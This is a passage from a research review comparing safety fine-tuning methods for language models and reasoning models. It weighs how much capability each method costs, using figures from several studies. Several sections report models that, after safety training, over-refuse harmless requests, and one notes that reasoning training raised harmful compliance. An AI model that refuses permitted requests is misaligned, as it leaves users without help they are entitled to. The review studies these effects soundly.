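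The staged training also lowered general knowledge. Compared with ordinary DPO, MMLU scores fell by 2.0 points on Llama 3 8B, 0.9 on Qwen3 8B and 3.0 on Yi 1.5 9B. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 3.2 points on Llama and rose slightly on the other two. Extra training can't explain these losses, because the number of updates was the same for Llama and Qwen, and a fifth lower for Yi. DPO measures each change against a reference copy of the model, and Kumar and colleagues replaced that copy after every stage. This probably let the models move further from their starting point, which would make them safer but also cause them to lose more of what they had learned before.

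They also trained models on three quarters of the data, and these were at least as safe as models trained with ordinary DPO on the full set. With half the data, Llama was still safer than after ordinary DPO, but Qwen was clearly less safe. They drew these smaller sets at random from each level of difficulty, so the experiment shows how the training method performs with less data but doesn't test the effect of keeping only hard examples.

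Only parts of this work apply to SFT. A developer can use either difficulty score to select SFT examples, and can present those examples in any order. The argument for moderate difficulty mostly does not apply, because SFT supplies the right response and so gives the model something to learn even when all its own answers are harmful. Ordinary SFT has no reference model in its loss, so there is no reference copy to replace. The best order for SFT is unknown. Kumar and colleagues went from easy to hard, while Gupta and colleagues presented their hardest half from hardest to easiest, and neither compared the two directions.

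### Harder examples or fewer updates

The smaller MMLU-Pro loss that Yin and colleagues found has two possible explanations. The model may learn more from each harder example, and so become safe with less damage to its other abilities. Or it may have lost less because it trained less. With their batch size of four, 700 examples give 175 updates, compared with about 10,000 for the full set.

The result from the set of 5,616 examples is inconclusive. Training on it took about 1,400 updates, a seventh as many as the full set, yet Llama's MMLU-Pro score was almost the same. If capability fell in proportion to the number of updates, Llama should have lost only about a seventh as much. But the damage may happen early in training and then level off, in which case only a very short run would avoid it.

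The missing control is a model trained on 700 random examples from the same 40,000, with the same settings and a similar number of tokens. If it matched the selected model on both safety and MMLU-Pro, the selection would have added nothing. If it had the same MMLU-Pro score but was less safe, the model would have learned more per update from hard examples, and their benefit to capability would come from letting the developer stop training sooner. Hard examples would themselves protect capability only if the random set reduced it more in the same number of updates. The loss calculation gives some reason to expect the random set to reduce it less, since a hard example tends to change the model more.

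Researchers have run equal-size comparisons for other kinds of selection. *STAR-1* (2025) compared 1,000 examples that scored high on a quality filter with 1,000 that scored lower, and the lower-scoring set gave an 11.9% lower safety rate. The control would also need several random samples. When Pham and colleagues compared selected and random sets of 500 examples, attack success had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points for each, as large as the gap between them. A single random sample could easily have hidden or exaggerated the difference.

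Yin and colleagues measured capability without a random set of equal size for comparison, and Gupta and colleagues trained on equal-size sets without measuring capability. Running MMLU-Pro and a mathematics test on models trained with Gupta and colleagues' hard and random halves would be an easy way to find out whether difficulty itself affects the alignment tax.

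## Safety training of reasoning models

Some of the largest capability losses from safety training have appeared in reasoning models, but other researchers have trained similar models on similar data and found almost no loss.

### Reasoning first, safety second

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage pipeline for producing a safe reasoning model. The first stage is reasoning training, in which a chat model learns from problems with long worked solutions or from reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Safety training then teaches the resulting reasoning model to refuse harmful requests.

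Safety training comes after reasoning training because reasoning training tends to undo a chat model's caution. Huang and colleagues gave 1,000 harmful requests to the chat version of Qwen2.5 32B, and it answered 16.7% of them harmfully. After reasoning training, the same model, called s1.1-32B, answered 60.4% harmfully. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, found a smaller effect in Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without reasoning. Turning on reasoning raised the share of unsafe final answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points across the four model sizes they tested. Both modes use the same weights, so this comparison shows the effect of reasoning before an answer, not of reasoning training.

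In a late stage of training its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek worked to improve reasoning, helpfulness and harmlessness together. Huang and colleagues tested a simplified pipeline whose second stage uses only safety data, and many other experiments do the same. The main reason is probably convenience. Fine-tuning a downloaded 32B reasoning model on a thousand refusals takes about ten minutes on eight powerful processors, while adding reasoning data would mean finding or generating solutions at the level the model has already reached. Leaving out reasoning data also makes the effect of the safety data easier to measure, but then nothing in that stage helps the model keep its reasoning ability.

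### A thousand refusals

Huang and colleagues used full-parameter fine-tuning to train s1.1-32B for five epochs on two safety datasets, each with 1,000 plain harmful requests and no harmless ones. In DirectRefusal, which they built, the reasoning is always the sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The other was a sample from SafeChain, in which a DeepSeek model reasons at length about each request before responding safely.

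The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three tests, along with the harmful score, also called the attack success rate. AIME24 has 30 problems from a mathematics competition, and GPQA has 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
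| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal stopped almost all the harmful answers, but it erased the model's capability gains from reasoning training and left it eight points below where it was before that training. The SafeChain sample lowered capability by seven points and only halved the harmful score.

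The safety test counts asking what "the f word" is in Spanish as a harmful request. Before safety training, s1.1-32B reasoned about this question for more than 700 words and found a correct answer. After SafeChain training, the model still tried to answer but wrongly concluded that Spanish has no such word beginning with "f". After DirectRefusal training, it refused at once.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other models built from the same chat model and measured reasoning with GPQA alone. DeepSeek-32B learned reasoning from R1's solutions, and LIMO-32B learned it from only 817 examples.

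| Starting model | Safety data | GPQA | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-32B | None | 55.56 | 50.7 |
| | DirectRefusal | 40.40 | 6.3 |
| | SafeChain | 54.55 | 42.1 |
| LIMO-32B | None | 49.49 | 29.5 |
| | DirectRefusal | 34.85 | 1.2 |
| | SafeChain | 41.41 | 30.5 |

DirectRefusal again lowered both models' scores by about 15 points. With SafeChain, DeepSeek-32B lost only one point, or two questions out of 198. Huang and colleagues suspect the drop was small because a related DeepSeek model wrote SafeChain's responses, so training on them changed DeepSeek-32B less. They still see a trade-off, because its harmful score also fell less than s1.1-32B's.

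LIMO-32B lost eight points on GPQA after safety fine-tuning and became no safer, which is harder to describe as a trade-off. Some of the loss must therefore come from the fine-tuning itself, whether or not the model learns to refuse.

Huang and colleagues did not run a control to show how much of the lost reasoning ability came from the safety content of the data. Such a control would train the same models for equally long on 1,000 harmless requests, with reasoning and answers of similar length. Its absence matters most for DirectRefusal, where every example teaches the model to stop reasoning after one sentence. A model trained this way could fail a hard mathematics problem without refusing it, and a thousand easy questions with equally brief reasoning might have caused much of the same loss. The results show that these two datasets usually reduced reasoning ability with these training settings,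 which is a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that the trade-off seems unavoidable in this pipeline.

### Small losses with SafeChain and STAR-1

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, had reported a much better result with their full dataset. They took 50,000 requests from WildJailbreak and generated five responses to each with a 70B model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions. They kept a request only if a safety classifier judged all five responses safe, then picked one of the five at random, which left 40,000 examples. For comparison, they built a second dataset with the same requests but with safe responses from GPT-3.5, which does not write out long reasoning.

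They fine-tuned two small R1-distilled models, which had also been trained on R1's solutions. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last two columns show how often the models responded safely to harmful requests. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and StrongREJECT a set of plain harmful requests.

| Model | Safety data | MATH-500 | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | StrongREJECT, safe | WildJailbreak, safe |
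|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | None | 83.4 | 40.0 | 39.3 | 36.4 | 49.6 |
| | GPT-3.5 responses | 79.4 | 33.3 | 14.5 | 95.2 | 96.8 |
| | SafeChain | 83.6 | 33.3 | 39.6 | 53.4 | 61.2 |
| Llama 8B | None | 86.6 | 16.7 | 40.4 | 46.6 | 48.8 |
| | GPT-3.5 responses | 70.0 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 98.1 | 97.2 |
| | SafeChain | 83.2 | 43.3 | 40.5 | 62.3 | 62.8 |

Training on GPT-3.5's short responses made the models very safe but cut their LiveCodeBench scores by more than half. Training on SafeChain preserved those scores and most of the models' mathematics performance, but the models still answered more than a third of the harmful requests unsafely. Both datasets contained the same requests, so the responses must account for these differences.

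Some of the gains in reasoning are doubtful. On HumanEval, another programming test, the Qwen model's score rose from 39.0% to 63.4% after training on SafeChain and to 62.2% after training on GPT-3.5's responses, although neither dataset was designed to teach programming. *STAR-1* reports a score of 73.8% on that test for the same model before safety training. Jiang and colleagues' starting score was therefore probably too low, perhaps because they applied a penalty on repeated words in the coding tests.

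Huang and colleagues present their result as contradicting this one, but the two experiments used different data. SafeChain's 40,000 examples include 22,112 that answer harmless requests with reasoning. These partly serve as general data, and the sample that Huang and colleagues used contained none of them. Jiang and colleagues also used a learning rate one fifth as high and started from R1-distilled models, the only kind on which Huang and colleagues also found almost no loss with SafeChain.

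The STAR-1 dataset shows that safety fine-tuning without harmless examples can cause only a small loss of reasoning ability. It contains 1,000 harmful requests, each with reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 that refers to a written safety policy. GPT-4o graded about 41,000 candidates, and the researchers kept only those with full marks, then balanced the categories. They fine-tuned five R1-distilled models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On average, safe responses rose from 54.0% to 94.0% and reasoning scores fell by 1.1 points. The 7B model's reasoning score fell the most, from 60.4% to 57.4%, while the 32B model's rose by 1.3 points.

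The researchers also trained the 7B model on SafeChain, which barely lowered its reasoning average. The average was 60.6% after 1,000 random examples and 59.7% after all 40,000. But the model gave safe responses only 67.1% of the time after the smaller set and 70.6% after the full one, compared with 93.3% after STAR-1.

Training on STAR-1 made models refuse some harmless requests. Adding 915 harmless variants of its requests, with reasoned answers, raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts that two models answered from 68.9% to 78.1%. Reasoning scores rose by about a point, but safe responses to harmful requests fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

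Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) retested both datasets in *Beyond SFT*. They argue that supervised safety training often damages reasoning, but their figures for STAR-1 show little damage. For the R1-distilled 7B model, the average over GPQA, MATH-500 and two years of AIME was 54.5% both before and after STAR-1, although GPQA alone fell by 1.7 points. For Qwen3-8B, the average rose from 67.7% to 68.1%.

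SafeChain did worse in their tests. It lowered the averages to 52.7% and 64.7%, and neither model became safer. Qwen3-8B's score on AttaQ, a set of harmful questions scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.73 to 0.49. Qwen3-8B was already fairly safe, and SafeChain's responses come from a model that was often unsafe. The responses had passed a filter, but imitating that model may still have made Qwen3-8B less cautious.

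Jia and colleagues recommend reinforcement learning instead of SFT. With STAR-1's prompts and a reward model, reinforcement learning made both models slightly safer than SFT did and raised most of their reasoning scores, though Qwen3-8B's GPQA score fell by about a point. The comparison is fair because both methods used the same requests, but it also shows that SFT on STAR-1 already came close to the reinforcement learning results.

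### The same dataset with a seventeen-point loss

Papers from 2026 still often describe a large loss of general capability from safety training. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) states that SFT on safe reasoning hurts general reasoning and achieves only limited safety. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports a heavy "safety tax", or loss of capability, with both SFT and reinforcement learning, and attributes part of the problem to models learning superficial cues in format and wording.

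The clearest conflict with the STAR-1 results comes from Xie and colleagues. When they trained s1.1-7B separately on each full dataset, its average score on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 40.7% with STAR-1, 21.1% with R1-ACT and 18.5% with DirectRefusal. The table compares their STAR-1 result with those for models of similar size. The averages cover different tests, so only the change within each row is comparable.

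| Source | Starting model | Learning rate | Reasoning before | Reasoning after STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *STAR-1* | R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 0.00001 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| Jia and colleagues | R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 0.000005 | 54.5 | 54.5 |
| Jia and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 0.000005 | 67.7 | 68.1 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | 0.00005 | 57.8 | 40.7 |

All these runs used five epochs, so the number of epochs can't explain the difference, but the learning rate could. Xie and colleagues set it five times as high as in the original STAR-1 experiments and ten times as high as Jia and colleagues did. The amount of training may also matter. The runs with small capability losses were short, since five epochs of STAR-1 take only about 40 updates with batches of 128 examples and 20 with batches of 256. Jia and colleagues also found that longer training on SafeChain substantially reduced reasoning,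 so they trained on it for a single epoch.

The starting model probably matters too. S1.1-7B learned its long reasoning from only 1,000 examples, so another 1,000 examples of a different kind may overwrite it easily. Experiments by Huang and colleagues, which used the same settings for every model, give some support for this. After training on SafeChain, DeepSeek-32B lost one point on GPQA, while s1.1-32B and LIMO-32B, which had each learned long reasoning from 1,000 examples or fewer, lost seven and eight.

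A different explanation is that STAR-1 suits R1-distilled models because R1 wrote its responses. Jia and colleagues found that STAR-1 made an IBM model, Granite 4.0 Tiny, hardly any safer, and that the dataset's text was less predictable to Granite than to the R1-distilled model. But Qwen3-8B is not an R1-distilled model, and it lost no reasoning with STAR-1. A poor match between the responses and the model therefore doesn't always lead to a large loss. (Xie and colleagues reduced the loss by having the model rewrite the responses in its own words.)

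Part of the seventeen-point loss may also come from how Xie and colleagues measured it. They allowed 5,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer together, whereas Jia and colleagues allowed 32,000. A model that reasons longer after safety training could run out of tokens before it answers. The model trained on R1-ACT scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options. That is far below chance, which again suggests that answers were missing or not recognized.

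Xie and colleagues' score for the original chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is another reason for caution. They report 19.2% on MATH-500, while *STAR-1* reports 65.2% and Mou and colleagues measured 71.2%. The token limit is unlikely to be the cause, because this model writes fairly short solutions. More likely, the scoring missed correct answers that were in an unexpected format. If safety training changed how s1.1-7B presents its answers, some of its lost points could have the same cause.

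Even the same recipe has produced different losses. Xie and colleagues repeated the DirectRefusal experiment on s1.1-32B with the learning rate and number of epochs that Huang and colleagues had used. GPQA scores fell to about 35% in both experiments, but MATH-500 scores fell from 92.6% to 74.4% in the repeat and from 91.6% to 48.8% in the original. The final MATH-500 scores differ by more than 25 points, which is larger than the whole loss that Xie and colleagues attribute to STAR-1.

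The high learning rate is still the most likely single cause of the STAR-1 disagreement, though the starting model and the scoring probably contributed. A direct test would be to train s1.1-7B and an R1-distilled model on STAR-1 at both a high and a low learning rate, then score all four resulting models with the same generous token limit.

### Mixing safety into reasoning training

Another option is to add the safety examples during reasoning training, so that the model never trains on safety data alone. Yong and Bach (2025) tried this with s1.1-7B in *Self-Jailbreaking*. They started from the chat model it was built from and repeated the reasoning training with the original settings, but added random samples from STAR-1 to the 1,000 science and mathematics examples. The smallest sample had about 50 examples.

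Those 50 examples made up about 5% of the mix, yet they lowered the attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 80.2% to 4.9%. Accuracy on GPQA and MATH-500 did not fall, with up to 8,000 tokens allowed for reasoning. The same mix lowered the attack success rate of a Llama 3 8B model from 81.7% to 8.1%. Yong and Bach report only safety results for the Llama model, so the evidence that the training preserves reasoning ability comes from one model and two benchmarks.

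Two things may explain why so little safety data was enough. About 95% of the examples rewarded good reasoning, so the model could not lower its loss much by reasoning less. The chat model also refused most harmful requests before this training began, so the safety examples only had to preserve that behavior, which may take less training than restoring it once it is lost.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of mixing from the effect of using so few examples. That would require training the finished s1.1-7B on the same 50 examples and testing its reasoning. Xie and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They measured the finished model's reasoning accuracy at 56.6% after training on 100 DirectRefusal examples and 16.4% after 600. A small dataset may therefore avoid much of the loss even without mixing.

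Yong and Bach also did not test their mixed model on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. This omission is important because the ten-example models over-refused heavily. STAR-1 contains only harmful requests, and the science problems look nothing like them, so the mix gave the model little training in telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

Mixing from the start also requires the original reasoning data and enough computing power to repeat the training. A developer who has only the finished model can instead add reasoning problems to the safety stage. Sun and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning. They began with a short round of SFT on harmful requests alone, which taught the model to assess a request, explain what was wrong with it, refuse and suggest something safer. They then ran a longer stage that mixed the safety data with mathematics and code, and the 7B model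 lost less than a point on average.

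## Who writes the safe responses and what they say

In most of the datasets described so far, another model wrote the safe responses. A developer can keep the requests and replace the responses, and in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, doing this made a large difference to programming scores. Their two sets of responses differed in who wrote them and in what they contained, and later experiments have tried to separate these two effects.

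### The distribution-gap hypothesis

A language model usually gives text in its own style a higher probability than text by a person or another model. According to the distribution-gap hypothesis, this difference causes much of the capability loss from safety training. For example, a model might normally decline a request with "I can't help with that", while the target response is "I must respectfully refrain from assisting". Training then has to make each of those unfamiliar words more probable, although only the decision to decline concerns safety. The extra changes can damage other abilities that depend on the same weights.

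In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B four harmful prompts with different kinds of target response and calculated the gradient, which indicates how strongly each response would change the weights. A fixed refusal gave a gradient of size 58.6, compared with 7.3 for responses that discussed each request in ordinary prose. An arbitrary fixed string gave 54.4, so the large gradient seems to come from unfamiliar text rather than from refusal itself. However, they measured only the model's last layer, before any training. In a related experiment, the model learned fixed refusals within about 100 steps, after which such examples have little further effect on the weights.

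Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, express the gap as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that Chen and colleagues used to compare two sets of responses. For a single request,

KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

Here p is the model's original distribution of responses, and r is the distribution of target responses, all of which pass a safety filter. The probability that the model's response passes the filter is α, and p⁺ is the distribution of its responses that pass. If a quarter of the model's responses pass, the first term is 1.39 for any dataset that passes the filter. The second term is zero if r is the same as p⁺ and positive otherwise. The equation is exact, but it doesn't show that a larger divergence reduces capability more, and Lee and colleagues note that divergence alone does not determine how well the trained model performs.

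### Rewriting responses in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues tested the hypothesis by having s1.1-7B rewrite its own training data. They asked the model to put the reasoning from an existing safety example in its own words, then did the same for the answer. In one case, "I should not answer this question!" became "For safety, I must not answer this question."

They rejected a rewrite if it ran past 5,000 tokens without finishing, or if it contained phrases such as "let me rewrite", which suggest that the model was commenting on the task instead of doing it. In either case, they kept the original text for that part of the example. They then fine-tuned the model on the resulting dataset, with the same settings as for the original. The table shows average scores on four reasoning tests and the average share of safe responses on three safety tests, in percent.

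| Safety data | Reasoning, original responses | Reasoning, rewritten | Safe, original responses | Safe, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | – | 38.3 | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting recovered about three quarters of the reasoning lost with DirectRefusal but only a fifth of that lost with STAR-1. Even the best result was nine points below the starting model. Xie and colleagues did not report whether rewriting also reduced the heavy over-refusal that the original DirectRefusal and STAR-1 data caused.

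The small gain with STAR-1 may reflect a weakness of the rewriting method. In a published example, the original reasoning reads like someone thinking aloud ("Okay, so the user is asking how to break into…"), while the rewritten version is a short summary with labels such as "Safety Decision". A model paraphrasing a text may write differently than it would if it saw only the user's request, so rewriting may not bring the text closer to the model's usual style, and could move it further away if the original was already close.

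Two further experiments used smaller samples of DirectRefusal. In the first, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% with 100 unrewritten examples to 16.4% with 600. In the second, Xie and colleagues kept the total at 600 examples, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4% as they raised the share of rewritten examples from none to all.

Both experiments include a run with 600 unrewritten examples, but accuracy is 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other. The paper does not explain the difference. The two figures may come from different benchmarks, since the model trained on all of DirectRefusal scored 10.2% on MATH-500 and 26.6% on GSM8K. If they come from the same benchmark, two nearly identical runs differed by more than 12 points. The changes within each experiment are about three times as large as that gap, so both effects are probably in the reported direction, but their exact size is uncertain.

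### Does similarity explain the loss?

Xie and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned models' answers on MATH-500 with the original model's, using two measures of shared wording and two of shared meaning. Models whose answers stayed closer to the original's generally kept more of their reasoning ability, and the researchers concluded that the shift in distribution is a main cause of the loss.

This correlation does not establish the cause. The similarity scores measure the model's output after training, but the hypothesis is about how far the training responses differ from the output of the model before training. A model that has learned to stop reasoning after one sentence will solve fewer problems and give answers that look less like its original ones, whatever made it stop. Similarity may be another measure of the damage. The larger samples in the first experiment also required more updates.

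The second experiment is better evidence because the number of examples stayed the same. But rewriting DirectRefusal also replaces a single repeated sentence of reasoning with many different ones, and this variety could have preserved the model's reasoning ability. Having another model of similar ability rewrite the same examples would help test this, because it would add variety without matching the style of the model being trained. Lee and colleagues observed a loss of reasoning ability with responses from another model of similar size, which suggests that authorship has some effect of its own.

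### Responses the model writes from scratch

Lee and colleagues' method, ThinkSafe, needs no existing responses. They took harmful and harmless requests from SafeChain and had each model respond to them before training. They added an instruction to the harmful requests only, saying that the prompt was harmful and that the model should refuse. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, then removed responses it classified as unsafe. For SFT, they paired each model's remaining responses with the original requests, so that it would learn to refuse without the instruction.

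The method works only if the model can already produce a sound refusal when told to. The instruction also affects the wording of the refusals, so they may not exactly match the ones the model would write unprompted. The table compares ThinkSafe with three datasets of outside responses on two small Qwen3 models. The first column of results shows the average rate of harmful answers over three tests, and all figures are percentages.

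| Model | Safety data | Harmful answers | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 62.6 | 5.2 | 45.0 |
| | DirectRefusal | 30.7 | 83.6 | 40.6 |
| | SafeChain | 60.4 | 0.0 | 39.9 |
| | STAR-1 | 48.4 | 22.4 | 41.7 |
| | ThinkSafe | 37.4 | 6.4 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 46.6 | 1.2 | 64.9 |
| | DirectRefusal | 26.7 | 61.6 | 64.0 |
| | SafeChain | 49.6 | 1.6 | 60.9 |
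| | STAR-1 | 30.6 | 10.8 | 65.0 |
| | ThinkSafe | 22.5 | 2.0 | 64.4 |

SafeChain is the fairest comparison for ThinkSafe because both use the same requests. ThinkSafe made both models much safer and preserved about four points more of their reasoning performance. But the responses also differed in content, since ThinkSafe's responses to harmful requests were refusals, while SafeChain's came from a model that wasn't told to refuse.

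The STAR-1 results fit the hypothesis less well. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all of STAR-1's responses, yet the 1.7B model lost no reasoning ability after training on them and scored slightly higher than when trained on its own responses. On Qwen3-4B, none of the three outside datasets changed the reasoning average by more than about half a point. Training on responses unlike the model's own is evidently not enough to cause a large loss, at least with LoRA, which Lee and colleagues used in all their experiments.

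### Training on the model's current output

In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that self-written responses solve only part of the problem, because the responses stay fixed while the model changes and SFT weights every token equally, although only a few determine whether the model refuses. To find those tokens, they compared Qwen3-0.6B's predictions with and without a safety instruction on its own answers to 500 harmful requests. The predictions differed most in the first ten tokens, especially at openers such as "Sure" and "Here", and the difference faded after about the thirtieth.

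Their alternative, OPSA, has no fixed target responses and so is not SFT. The model being trained (the student) first writes a response with its current weights. A frozen copy of the original model (the teacher) then reads the same request and response, preceded by an instruction that the student does not see. For a harmful request the instruction demands a refusal, and for a harmless one it demands a helpful answer. Training moves the student's probabilities for each token toward the teacher's, with the loss

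L = Σₜ KL(teacher(· | c, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ student(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

where c is the instruction, x the request and y the student's response. (The main experiments average this divergence with its reverse.) Suppose that only two openers are possible, and that the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.2. That position adds 1.15 to the loss. Later in the response, where the two models make the same predictions, the loss is zero and training changes nothing.

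Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with SafeChain and ThinkSafe on five reasoning models, using full-parameter fine-tuning and requests from the same source. The table shows each model's average score on five tests of mathematics, science and programming.

| Model | Before safety training | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 | 39.1 | 44.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4 | 66.3 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
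| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
| R1-distilled 1.5B | 61.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |
| R1-distilled 8B | 73.0 | 69.5 | 71.1 | 71.8 |

On average, the models lost 4.5 points with SafeChain, 3.5 with ThinkSafe and 0.4 with OPSA. Replacing an outside model's responses with self-written ones reduced the loss by only a point, and two of the five models kept more of their reasoning ability with SafeChain than with ThinkSafe. The comparison somewhat favors SafeChain, because ThinkSafe made the models much safer. After ThinkSafe, they gave harmful answers to an average of 17% of harmful requests, compared with 41% after SafeChain and 12% after OPSA. A version of SafeChain that made the models as safe as ThinkSafe did might well have reduced their reasoning ability more.

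More than half of OPSA's three-point advantage over ThinkSafe comes from HumanEval, one of the two programming tests. Fu and colleagues ran both programming tests with the penalty on repeated words that may have distorted scores in the original SafeChain experiments. On the other three tests, OPSA's advantage averages 2.3 points, mostly from GPQA.

It is also unclear how much of this advantage comes from using responses the student generates during training. At each position, OPSA gives the student the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, whereas SFT gives it one correct token. Training a student on the teacher's probabilities for ThinkSafe's fixed responses would separate the two effects. Generating new responses throughout training also makes OPSA slower. Lee and colleagues found that on Qwen3-0.6B, ThinkSafe came close to on-policy self-distillation, the general method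 behind OPSA, in both safety and reasoning, and took much less time.

The choice of instruction affects over-refusal. Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidate instructions and measured how often each turned an unsafe answer by the original model into a safe one. They then trained three models with each of three instructions, and more effective instructions led to fewer harmful answers. Their appendix shows that over-refusal rose correspondingly, although they state that it did not. Qwen3-0.6B refused 0.3% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests when trained with the weakest instruction and 23.5% when trained with the strongest.

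They also tested whether OPSA's advantage depends on the size and mix of the data, using Qwen3-0.6B and the R1-distilled 1.5B model. They trained on 10% to 100% of SafeChain's requests and measured a combined score for harmful answers and over-refusal. OPSA beat ThinkSafe at every size, by an average of 6.6 points on the Qwen model and 7.6 on the R1-distilled model. With 10% of the requests, it led by 8.3 and 5.5 points, respectively.

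Fu and colleagues varied the mix by combining 8 to 128 harmful requests with one, two, five or ten times as many harmless ones. OPSA scored higher than ThinkSafe in all 24 combinations on the Qwen model and in 22 of 24 on the other. These results show that OPSA's lead persists across data sizes and mixes, but not that the method is insensitive to them, as Fu and colleagues claim. They scored these runs only on safety and over-refusal, so it is unknown whether OPSA's advantage in reasoning also holds with little data or a different mix.

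### Refusal statements and rationales

The content of a safe response can matter even when its author stays the same. *Refuse without Refusal* separates the refusal statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") from the rationale, such as a reminder that counterfeiting money is illegal. The researchers mixed 1,024 general examples with safety examples from the dataset by Bianchi and colleagues. A larger Llama model wrote versions of the safe responses with only the statement, only the rationale, or both. The table shows the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answered after each kind of training.

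| Safety examples | Statement only | Statement and rationale | Rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48 | 39 | 71 |
| 512 | 32 | 37 | 75 |
| 1,024 | 24 | 36 | 71 |
| 2,048 | 16 | 35 | 70 |

More safety data made over-refusal much worse when the safe responses were only refusal statements, but had almost no effect when they were only rationales. If the general data stayed at 1,024 examples, the safety share rose from 20% to 67% over the same range, so the harm from a high share also seems to depend on what the safe responses contain. In other models, more safety data lowered the percentage of prompts answered even with rationales alone, from 68 to 60 for Gemma 2 9B and from 65 to 54 for Qwen2.5 7B, though both still answered far more than the versions trained on statements. All these answer rates are low partly because the scoring counted an answer with a disclaimer as a refusal.

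The greater length of rationales does not explain the difference. When the researchers cut each rationale to its first sentence, about the length of a refusal statement, Llama still answered 74% of the harmless prompts. Starting every response with the same words seems to cause much of the over-refusal, even when those words contain no refusal. Adding "Thank you for asking!" to the start of every rationale lowered the percentage answered from 71 to 44. For refusal statements, using 15 different wordings instead of the original one raised the percentage from 39 to 55, and moving the statement to the end of the response raised it to 60.

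A further experiment suggests that the model ties the opening refusal statement to particular words. The researchers added refusal statements only to the training responses for requests containing "shoot", about a fifth of the safety examples. The model then answered 72% of harmless prompts containing that word, such as questions about photography, compared with 88% after training on rationales alone. Rationales may avoid this problem because they differ with each request, which encourages the model to use more of the prompt than one alarming word. Training on rationales that named the requested action led the model to answer 80% of harmless prompts, compared with 66% for generic rationales.

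Leaving out the refusal statement sometimes made models slightly less safe. On one set of plain harmful requests, Llama complied with 6% after training on 256 rationales and 2% after training on refusal statements. For Mistral 7B with 512 examples, the figures were 12% and 2%. On four other safety benchmarks, some with disguised requests, models trained on rationales alone were about as safe as those trained on both rationales and refusal statements.

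The effect on general capability is less certain than the paper suggests in calling the differences negligible. For three of the four models, the averages over six tests were within 1.5 points of one another. But Qwen2.5 7B scored 81.9% on GSM8K after training on statements and 69.2% after training on rationales, while Gemma scored about seven points higher with rationales. This may be variation between runs, because the direction is not consistent across models, but a difference of 12.7 points is too large to dismiss. The comparison also doesn't include models trained on the general data alone, so it can't show how much any of the safety data reduced capability.

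### Natural responses and partial answers

Zhang and colleagues mainly studied whether safety survives later fine-tuning. They asked chat models to analyze how and why each request was harmful, and used the explanations as target responses. They trained three base models on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, pairing the harmful ones with either these explanations or fixed refusals. They then trained the models on another 10,000 harmless instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on AdvBench, a set of plain harmful requests, after each stage.

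| Model | Fixed refusals | After further training | Natural responses | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.3 | 74.8 | 28.8 | 58.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9 | 86.5 | 10.5 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9 | 79.8 | 35.1 | 60.6 |

Natural responses made all three models safer at both stages, although every model still answered most harmful requests after further training. Safety tended to last longer when the original model assigned a higher probability to the trained model's safe responses. The correlation was moderate within each pairing of model and dataset (0.49 to 0.67) and weak across all of them (0.28). Zhang and colleagues call this probability measure "a distributional proxy rather than a causal quantity", which is more cautious than Xie and colleagues' reading of their similarity scores.

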